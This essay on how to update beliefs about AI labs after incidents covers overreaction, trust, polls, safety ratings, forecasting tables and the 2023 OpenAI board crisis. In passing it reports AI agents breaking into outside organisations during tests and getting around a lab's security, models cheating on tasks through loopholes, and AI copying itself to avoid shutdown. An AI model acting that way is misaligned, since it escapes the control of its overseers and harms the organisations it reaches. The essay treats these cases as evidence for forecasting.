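Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. A similar pattern appeared when people had money at stake. Prices in sports betting and stock-index options moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end.

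The theory covers only news whose direction is clear. When people can't tell whether an event is good or bad news, the model predicts that their beliefs will change little. That may be why a lab's disclosure of its own failure, which suggests weak security but also candour, often changes people's beliefs less than a leak does. Research by Kwon and Tang, which Augenblick and colleagues cite, suggests that investors overreact more to kinds of news that have included extreme cases. If the same is true of AI incidents, people may treat a minor break-in by an AI agent as stronger evidence than it is, because they can imagine a catastrophic one.

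How people react also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer a hidden state or to forecast an outcome. They underreacted when inferring and overreacted when forecasting. After a breach, a reader might therefore raise their estimate that the lab is careless too little and their estimate that it will soon have another breach too much, although the second estimate should follow from the first. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict more overreaction when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy, which fairly describes news about AI companies.

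### A test for beliefs that move too much

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio of a breach or a firing. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that doesn't need it. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain, because they should be learning something. If their beliefs swing back and forth without getting closer to 0% or 100%, they are probably overreacting.

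If *p* is the probability someone gives a claim, their uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof is short. If *p* changes to *q*, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

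By the conservation of expected evidence, the average value of *q* is *p*, so the average of the right-hand side is zero.

Here is an invented series. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that a lab will miss one of its published safety commitments by the end of the year. They go up to 60% after a resignation, down to 35% after a reassuring audit and up to 65% after a leak. The year ends without a missed commitment, so the final value is 0%. The movement is

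0.30² + 0.25² + 0.30² + 0.65² = 0.665

The forecaster's initial uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and it has fallen to zero. Their beliefs moved about three times as much as they should have expected.

By comparison, a forecaster who learned nothing all year would stay at 30% until the end. They would then have a 70% chance of dropping to 0%, a movement of 0.09, and a 30% chance of rising to 100%, a movement of 0.49. The average movement is 0.21, exactly the initial uncertainty.

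One series of forecasts proves little, because even a perfect forecaster sometimes gets misleading news. For forecasts that start at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25, but ruling out Bayesian updating with 95% confidence takes far more. Augenblick and Rabin first derive a threshold of 2.69, then lower it to 2.07 with a more complicated proof. Their simulations suggest that the true threshold is nearer 1.31. People who want to test themselves should therefore combine many questions. As a rule of thumb, the usual statistical version of the test needs a total movement of at least 3.

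When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters answering nearly 300 geopolitical questions, they found that forecasts moved about 20% too much on average. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so the tendency seems to be partly a personal trait. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal overall. This is compatible with the later finding about betting, because overreaction early in a game can offset underreaction near the end.

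One cause of excess movement is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what one believed before. People who do this follow the latest news and never settle on a view. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that they can even become less sure of a claim after seeing evidence for it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a lab is careful, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then reads a mildly favourable report that is 1.5 times as likely if the lab is careful as if it isn't. The odds should rise to 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. If they give their earlier opinion only half its proper weight, they start from the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the report raises the odds only to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

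People can also err by changing their beliefs too little. Those with strong confirmation bias read new evidence as agreeing with what they already think, so they become very certain without wavering much.

### Why trust falls faster than it rises

In 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic published the best-known study of how events affect trust. He gave students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their home and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only item that raised trust substantially was about a board of local citizens and environmentalists that would monitor the plant and have the legal power to shut it down.

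Slovic called this the asymmetry principle and suggested several reasons for it. Accidents and lies are definite events that people notice, while good management mostly produces no noticeable events. People also give bad news more weight and tend to find its sources more believable. Once they distrust an organisation, they avoid contact with it or interpret its actions in ways that maintain their distrust.

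In 2004 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad news had more effect on trust overall. But many respondents already opposed the technology, and people with clear views, for or against, mostly read events as supporting those views. Bad news still had the stronger effect among people in the middle. So trust may seem more fragile than it is partly because people who already distrust a technology take bad news as confirmation.

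Neither study shows that the asymmetry is a mistake, because bad news is often more informative than good news. We would expect a careful plant to go a month without an accident, but we would expect the same of most careless ones. The likelihood ratio of such a month is therefore close to 1, and the students were right to be unimpressed. In the earlier example of dishonest leaders, it took about six truthful accounts to cancel out a false one. The citizens' board was different because it changed what the managers could get away with.

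Giving bad news more weight than good news becomes an error when people dismiss good news that could easily have been bad. Suppose an outside auditor makes an unannounced visit that 95% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones would pass. A careless lab is 14 times as likely as a careful one to fail, while a careful lab is about 3.2 times as likely as a careless one to pass. A failure should therefore count for more, but someone who would change their mind after a failure and ignore a pass is inconsistent.

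Slovic also argued in 1987 that an accident matters for what it signals as well as for the harm it does, which helps to explain strong reactions to small accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm because it suggests that nobody has the technology under control. He gave the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, which killed no one at the time but led to stricter regulation and much greater public opposition to nuclear power.

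A strong reaction to one incident can be sound while people know little about a technology, because the accident rate could plausibly be low or high and a single incident is evidence about which. The break-in at Hugging Face provided such evidence, regardless of how much damage it did. An eleventh incident should alarm people much less, unless it is of a new kind.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

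In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a surgeon's decision to operate on a heart patient. All of them knew the same risk of death as the surgeon had, but some heard that the patient lived and others that he died. Those who heard that he lived rated the decision as better. This effect, called outcome bias, was an error here because the participants already knew everything the surgeon had known, so the outcome was no further evidence about the surgeon's judgement. In real cases outsiders seldom know that much, so a bad outcome can be a reason to suspect a bad decision.

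The AI companies that let a contractor test their models without checking the contractor's internet connections all made the same mistake, whether or not a model went on to attack a real organisation. People who know the connections went unchecked should therefore judge these companies alike. They would learn something about supervision from the attack only if they didn't yet know how the tests were set up.

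Hindsight bias is the tendency to think afterwards that an event was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with accounts of little-known historical episodes, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had been told how an episode ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

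Hindsight bias can make people update too much or too little. After a breach, old warnings look obvious and the managers who missed them look reckless, which exaggerates the case against the lab. But people who feel they knew it all along will see no reason to change their minds, even if they would have given the breach only a 5% chance a month earlier.

People also misread near misses, in which luck prevents a disaster. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in 2008 with accounts of a space mission whose manager had made questionable decisions. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one and much more favourably than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses took more risks. Tinsley, Dillon and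 Matthew Cronin later found that the way a near miss is described affects how people respond. People who saw a hurricane's near miss as a disaster that almost happened became more cautious, while those who saw it as a disaster that didn't happen became less cautious.

If only luck separates a near miss from a disaster, both are equally good evidence about the safeguards. Suppose one in ten escapes by AI agents does serious harm, depending only on which system the agent happens to reach. Each harmless escape is then as much evidence about the lab's containment as the harmful one. When an OpenAI agent entered the Australian health-statistics portal, the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. That is reassuring about OpenAI's security only if a safeguard protected the data, not if the agent simply wasn't looking for it.

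### When every event supports one's own side

In work published in 1991, the psychologist Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of a technology, such as nuclear power, read the same description of a breakdown that stopped short of disaster. Supporters noticed that the safeguards had worked, while opponents noticed that the breakdown had happened at all. Both groups tended to become more convinced of their original views.

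Two reasonable people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If a lab promptly shuts down a system that has failed, someone who thinks careless labs never catch their own failures will trust the lab more, while someone who thinks careful labs never need a shutdown will trust it less. But each must then accept that a different event would have moved their trust in the opposite direction. A critic who takes a contained breach as proof that AI is out of control, and would have said the same about an uncontained one, isn't using the containment as evidence.

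### What the 2026 polls can show

Public opinion of AI changed less after the incidents of summer 2026 than people who follow AI news closely might expect. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, and 11% thought its effect was positive. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the 39% was the highest share since the question was first asked in March.

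The rise could easily be due to chance. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of 3 points for its sample of 1,277 adults. If August's poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between the two polls is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so the real change could have been between a fall of about 1 point and a rise of about 7. The comparison also can't show the effect of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before either poll.

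Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports similar figures, apparently from another round of the same question: 35% called the effect negative, 10% called it positive, and a majority called it mixed. News reports of the September poll described everyone who answered neither "negative" nor "positive" as unsure or not answering. If the question was the same, many of those people had probably answered "mixed" and were not unsure.

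The share of Americans with a negative view of AI appeared to jump from 39% to 57% in October, mostly because the surveys offered different answers. Nearly everyone picked a side in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, where 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when there is one, as 37% did in a Pew Research Center survey. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

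Longer comparisons suggest slow changes that began before the summer. CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI* reports that 73% of Americans were worried about the growing use of AI in June 2026, compared with 68% in 2023. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described views as souring in March. Opinion can also return to an earlier level. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Someone who began following the polls in 2025 would see a sharp loss of confidence, even though the share has barely changed since 2023.

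None of this shows that the public underreacted. A question about AI's effect on society covers jobs, schools and medicine as well as the conduct of a few companies, so a break-in should hardly affect the answer. September's poll did include a question about the companies, and 73% of respondents worried that they hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, but a single poll can't show a change. Polls like these also don't measure how sure people are, so someone who goes from 60% to 90% confident that AI is harmful gives the same answer both times.

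### Checks on one's own reaction

Readers can't remove these biases by knowing about them, but some simple checks make them easier to catch:

- Write down a probability for the claim before reading any commentary. If the event has already happened, look for something you wrote or said earlier instead of trusting your memory of what you expected.
- Imagine that the same people made the same decisions and the outcome was different. If your opinion of their judgement changes, find out whether the outcome told you anything about what they knew at the time.
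- When nothing terrible happened, ask what prevented it. Give credit for a safeguard and none for luck.
- Put the event at a lab you feel differently about. If a breach at one company looks like recklessness and the same breach at another looks like bad luck, you need a reason that you could defend to someone who prefers the other company.
- Say what the opposite news would have done. If a failed audit would lower your trust, work out how much a pass should raise it.
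- Estimate the likelihood ratio, even roughly. Below about 2, the card experiments suggest that you are more likely to overreact, and well above 2 that you are more likely to underreact. The exact switching point probably differs outside the laboratory.
- Keep a record of your forecasts on a dozen or more questions, and compare the total movement with the total fall in uncertainty. If you have moved much more than you have learned, make your next few updates smaller.

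## Weighing one event against the longer record

A record of forecasts helps forecasters catch overreactions and check whether adjusting for events works better than sticking to the base rate.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 someone wants to forecast whether Google will disclose during the year that one of its models has broken into another outside organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading AI companies. Four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) disclosed such a break-in in 2026, which gives a base rate of 44%. The forecaster raises the estimate to 50% because Google has already disclosed one break-in, and records the date, the number and the reason. At the end of June an outside auditor reports that Google has repaired its test environments, and the forecaster lowers the estimate to 40%. Google discloses no further break-in that year.

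Forecasting tournaments usually score such a record with the Brier score. If *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, then

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 2, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. This forecaster scored 0.5 for the first half of the year and 0.32 for the second, an average of 0.41. Someone who had stayed at 44% all year would have scored about 0.39, so the adjustments made the forecast slightly worse. On a single question, that could be bad luck. If it happened over several dozen questions, the forecaster should adjust less from the base rate.

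### How accurate forecasters update

The best evidence on how accurate forecasters respond to news comes from the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock's team won between 2011 and 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions, mostly about world politics, and could change their forecasts whenever they liked. They measured how often and how far each person moved a forecast on half of the questions, and measured accuracy on the other half, so that luck on one set couldn't create a link between updating habits and accuracy.

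The average person made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and moved by about 20 percentage points. Splitting people at the middle on both habits gave these results:

| Updating habit | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Forecasters who made small updates were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and they had less to correct, so their accuracy doesn't show that people should make smaller updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making updates 20% to 30% larger would have improved them by about 0.3%.

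People who updated their forecasts often had no better first forecasts than anyone else, but they had the best final ones. They also logged in more and opened more news links, so they were probably just following events more closely.

The researchers had randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training, which covered base rates, combining sources and updating. Training improved accuracy by 8% to 10% and made updates 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller updates account for 29% of the improvement, with an interval of 9% to 55%. The researchers didn't randomly assign the size of updates, so the experiment shows that training improved accuracy but not that smaller updates did. Learning to use base rates may have improved people's first forecasts, which then needed less revision. The researchers warn that telling forecasters to make small updates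 wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

They also warn that the findings may not apply where large shifts are common, such as in clinical drug trials, which publish their data in a few highly informative steps. News about AI labs can arrive the same way. Outsiders may learn almost nothing about how a company treats its safety staff for a year, and then read hundreds of internal emails in a court filing.

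Base rates have been a poor guide to AI progress. In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the best forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts he spoke to think these misses may amount to a single mistake, since AI abilities tend to rise together. Others think AI may be a field where reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models, works better than adjusting a historical rate.

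This should worry people who forecast what models can do more than people who forecast whether managers keep promises, though some claims involve both. Anyone who estimated the rate of break-ins from years when models were too weak to break into anything would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

### Ratings, promises and incident counts

The most widely reported rating of AI labs is the index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades. On its scale, a C is worth 2.0, a C+ is worth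 2.3 and an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not rated |

The gap between the highest and lowest grades is large enough to be meaningful, but small changes are not. OpenAI fell to a C, but it missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The Institute had also added two indicators since the winter, on safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the changes in grades. It keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed.

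Ten of the index's 37 indicators are about sharing information, including whether a company took part in the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company that disagrees with that statement loses credit for its opinion rather than its conduct. The four highest-ranked companies are also the four that disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026. The ranking still has some value, because these companies have some of the most capable models and may be more likely to find and admit their failures. But a high grade doesn't mean a company will have few incidents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes a similar point, that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

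An average can also hide what a reader cares about most. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the panel criticised the top-ranked company, Anthropic, for "questionable military engagements". A reader asking about military use needs the evidence for that indicator rather than the overall grade.

Tests of the models themselves can give a different picture. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes to score well on a task without completing it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Yet two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. So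 even the claim that "Google's models are unsafe" is too vague for one number to support.

The index is useful for judging the break-ins of July 2026 because its evidence stopped in June. A forecaster can use its grades to set a prior and then update on the break-ins. Doing this with a later edition that includes the break-ins would count them twice.

A company's record of keeping promises is more direct evidence of its trustworthiness. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. For protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), the average was 17%. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a zero might mean that a company broke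 its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. Zeros are especially hard to interpret for security, because companies have good reasons not to publish details.

Companies can also change their promises before they have a chance to break them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement. A study that measures only compliance with current policies would miss this change, because a company can weaken its policies and still comply with them fully.

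The White House accord of September 2026 gives forecasters new promises to track. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, have an outside party assess it, and name an independent board committee to receive the reports. These commitments go little further than the companies' earlier ones, but outsiders can at least check whether a committee exists.

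Incident databases are the least suitable of these sources for comparing labs. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects news reports of harm involving AI and groups those about the same incident. It is useful for learning what kinds of failure have happened before. But the number of entries depends on press attention and on how many incidents people detect, and the database doesn't record how many times something could have gone wrong. Anthropic's first search of its own test records was unusual in providing both the number of incidents and the number of runs, and it found about one incident in every 47,000 runs.

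### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its training delay

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The pledge had appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later, the company took a cautious step that appeared costly.

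Anthropic rewrote the promise before having to act on it, so the change was not a breach. But the change is strong evidence that a pledge to stop does little to bind a lab that can revise it alone. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, since three of them retreated in a similar way.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Business Standard reports that he said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable.

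People disagree about whether good news like this should count as much as bad news. Good news is often weaker evidence, as in the earlier example of dishonest leaders, but a good act can count as much as a failure if a company that didn't care would rarely do the same.

In this example with invented numbers, a reader is initially 50% confident that Anthropic will accept a large commercial loss for safety when no law requires it. A company that fits this claim would have had a 20% chance of dropping its pause pledge, and one that doesn't would have had a 60% chance. The ratio is 1/3, so learning that Anthropic dropped the pledge lowers the reader's confidence to 25%. If a company that fits the claim had a 30% chance of announcing a costly delay for safety, and one that doesn't had a 10% chance, the ratio is 3, and such an announcement would raise the reader's confidence back to 50%.

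The result depends heavily on that 10%. If the company gave up little by delaying, perhaps because the data or the chips wouldn't have been ready in November anyway, many companies would have presented the delay as a safety measure. Raising the 10% to 24% reduces the ratio to 1.25 and leaves the claim with a probability of about 29%.

Outsiders can only partly judge how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Six weeks is a long time in this industry, but the delay applies to pre-training, so other research can continue. KTVU reports that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut eleven days earlier. Investors had therefore already paid when it announced the delay, so the news could not lower the offering price, but Anthropic now had public shareholders to disappoint. The delay did not follow an incident, which counts in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI paused much of its own work in September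 and says this hurt its competitive position, but it did so after a model had got around its security, when even a fairly careless company might have felt it had to.

The delay suggests only that Anthropic's current leaders will slow down when they judge it wise. It is little evidence about whether the company would stop when its leaders would rather not, which the old pledge was supposed to ensure. It also does not change the estimate of how well Anthropic secured its tests in the spring.

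What happens next will be more informative than the announcement. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. An extension while rivals were releasing new models would be harder to explain as public relations. If training began on schedule with no explanation of what had improved, the delay should be treated as weak evidence.

### Scoring an event before it happens

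Forecasters can work out in advance how much they would learn from an event. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has tried this on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about this and 11 sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with excellent records. The two groups spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for events that would change their minds. Nearly all of these events would either happen or fail to happen by 2030.

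For each event, a participant gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't, since the two probabilities of catastrophe, weighted by how likely the event is to happen or not, must average to the original forecast. In their example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't.

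The value of information is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change the forecast of another. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% usually matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If U is the catastrophe and C the event, it works out as

value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

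where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) measures uncertainty. It is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. Dividing the result by H(P(U)) gives the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove. For Alice this is about 2%, which was high enough to rank among the most informative questions for the worried group.

Here are some of the groups' answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't combine exactly.

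| Event | Group | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | If it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Worried | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.90% |
| War between major powers | Worried | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second deadlier | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
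| US law requires testing before release | Worried | 80% | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

The sceptics said the two disasters would make them 13 times as worried, but they thought the disasters so unlikely that waiting for them would teach them almost nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags, and distinguish them from questions that are informative on average.

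Even the most informative question removed only about 5% of the uncertainty for the median participant in the worried group and 10% for the median sceptic. The finding by evaluators would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides. These effects are small partly because 2030 is a long way from 2100, and partly because someone who starts at 0.1% can't coherently expect a large change. Nobody asked the participants what they would think if several surprising events all happened.

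In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three top forecasters about what would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight forecasters, nearly all sceptical of the risk, scored them. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were about nine times as informative as the popular ones.

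The improvement took a great deal of work, much of it in wording the questions. One question asked whether AI systems would take power from citizens by 2030 and listed exactly what would count, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Eight people are too few for the exact scores to mean much, and nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as they said they would.

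The same method works for a claim about a lab. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that a certain lab will break one of its published safety commitments in 2027. These figures are invented:

| Possible news by June | Chance of it | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leak shows that managers overruled the safety team | 3% | 70% | 28.8% | 1.7% |
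| The outside assessor reports serious failings | 40% | 50% | 16.7% | 10.4% |
| A safety researcher resigns in protest | 60% | 32% | 27% | 0.2% |

The leak would move the forecast twice as far as a bad assessment, but the assessment is about six times as valuable to know about. The forecaster should note when the assessment is due and read it even if no newspaper covers it. The resignation is worth almost nothing here, although it would probably get more attention than the assessment.

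Writing such a table takes a few minutes and makes it harder to cheat later. If the leak comes and the forecaster wants to go to 95%, they should be able to name something in the leak that they hadn't imagined when they wrote 70%. If June arrives without a leak or a bad assessment, they should lower their forecast to the figure in the table, which people rarely remember to do when nothing has happened.

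These numbers measure what an event would indicate, not what it would cause. Rosenberg and colleagues note that if governments passed strict AI laws, someone might think the laws made everyone safer and still become more worried, because alarming developments had probably prompted the laws.

### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026, METR's findings about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led many forecasters to change their minds at the same time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, had given AI a 50% chance of being able to take over AI research by about 2030. He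 moved that date to 2027.

Mowshowitz thought the revisions were in the right direction but late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote. He also worried that some people were now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

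Bayes' rule gives a way to check his complaint. The probability of a claim after an event can't be higher than its earlier probability divided by the probability of the event:

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Suppose someone gave a 30% chance to AI taking over AI research by the end of 2027, and was 80% sure that METR would confirm a large acceleration. Confirmation could then raise their forecast to 37.5% at most. If they jumped to 60%, either they had really given confirmation no more than a 50% chance, or they were reacting to evidence they already had.

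Some of them had good reason to wait. A company about to sell shares benefits from seeming to make rapid progress, so METR's access to Anthropic's internal data and staff made its estimate better evidence than Anthropic's own claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had also given only about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as they did, and an event that surprising can justify a large update. But the group described METR's report as the biggest of many influences, so the group could have made part of the change earlier, as the others appeared.

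A small change in someone's forecast can also sound like a change of worldview when a headline reports it as a date. If someone gives a development a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030, raising the 40% by ten points moves their median date three years earlier.

When several respected forecasters shortened their estimates, readers should mostly have counted one piece of evidence, because the forecasters were all responding to METR. In *Roots of Disagreement*, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether people they respected would change their minds about the risk. Being swayed by respected people can be sensible when they know something new, but not when everyone has read the same document.

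All of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think that AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, while Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. If their figures were 60% and 45%, and AI did reach that point in 2027, the result would favour the group's judgement by a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. One dramatic result wouldn't settle who was the better forecaster, though a longer record of smaller questions might.

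## Worked case: the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, although Microsoft and other investors had put billions of dollars into its for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, but no duty to make money for those investors. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive.

The board had six members that November. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and board chair, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

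### The five days

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Microsoft heard the news minutes before everyone else. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his board seat and quit the company that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

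On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that Altman's firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board began talking to him.

By Sunday night the talks had failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

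On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive but not, at first, as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman also accepted an outside investigation.

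Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but its job offer made the staff's threat to quit believable. The board couldn't stop employees from leaving together to keep working with Altman on Microsoft's computers, which OpenAI already relied on. Employees also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

### Explanations from the first week

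Since the board wouldn't say what Altman had concealed, other people supplied explanations.

Many commentators assumed that the board removed Altman over a dispute about safety. Sutskever helped lead a team looking for ways to control future AI systems, and according to news reports, he feared that Altman was moving too fast. Soon after his appointment, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

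A more exciting theory involved a secret technical advance. On 22 November Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that researchers had warned the board in a letter about a discovery called Q* that they thought could threaten humanity. The Verge then reported that a source denied the board had ever received such a letter.

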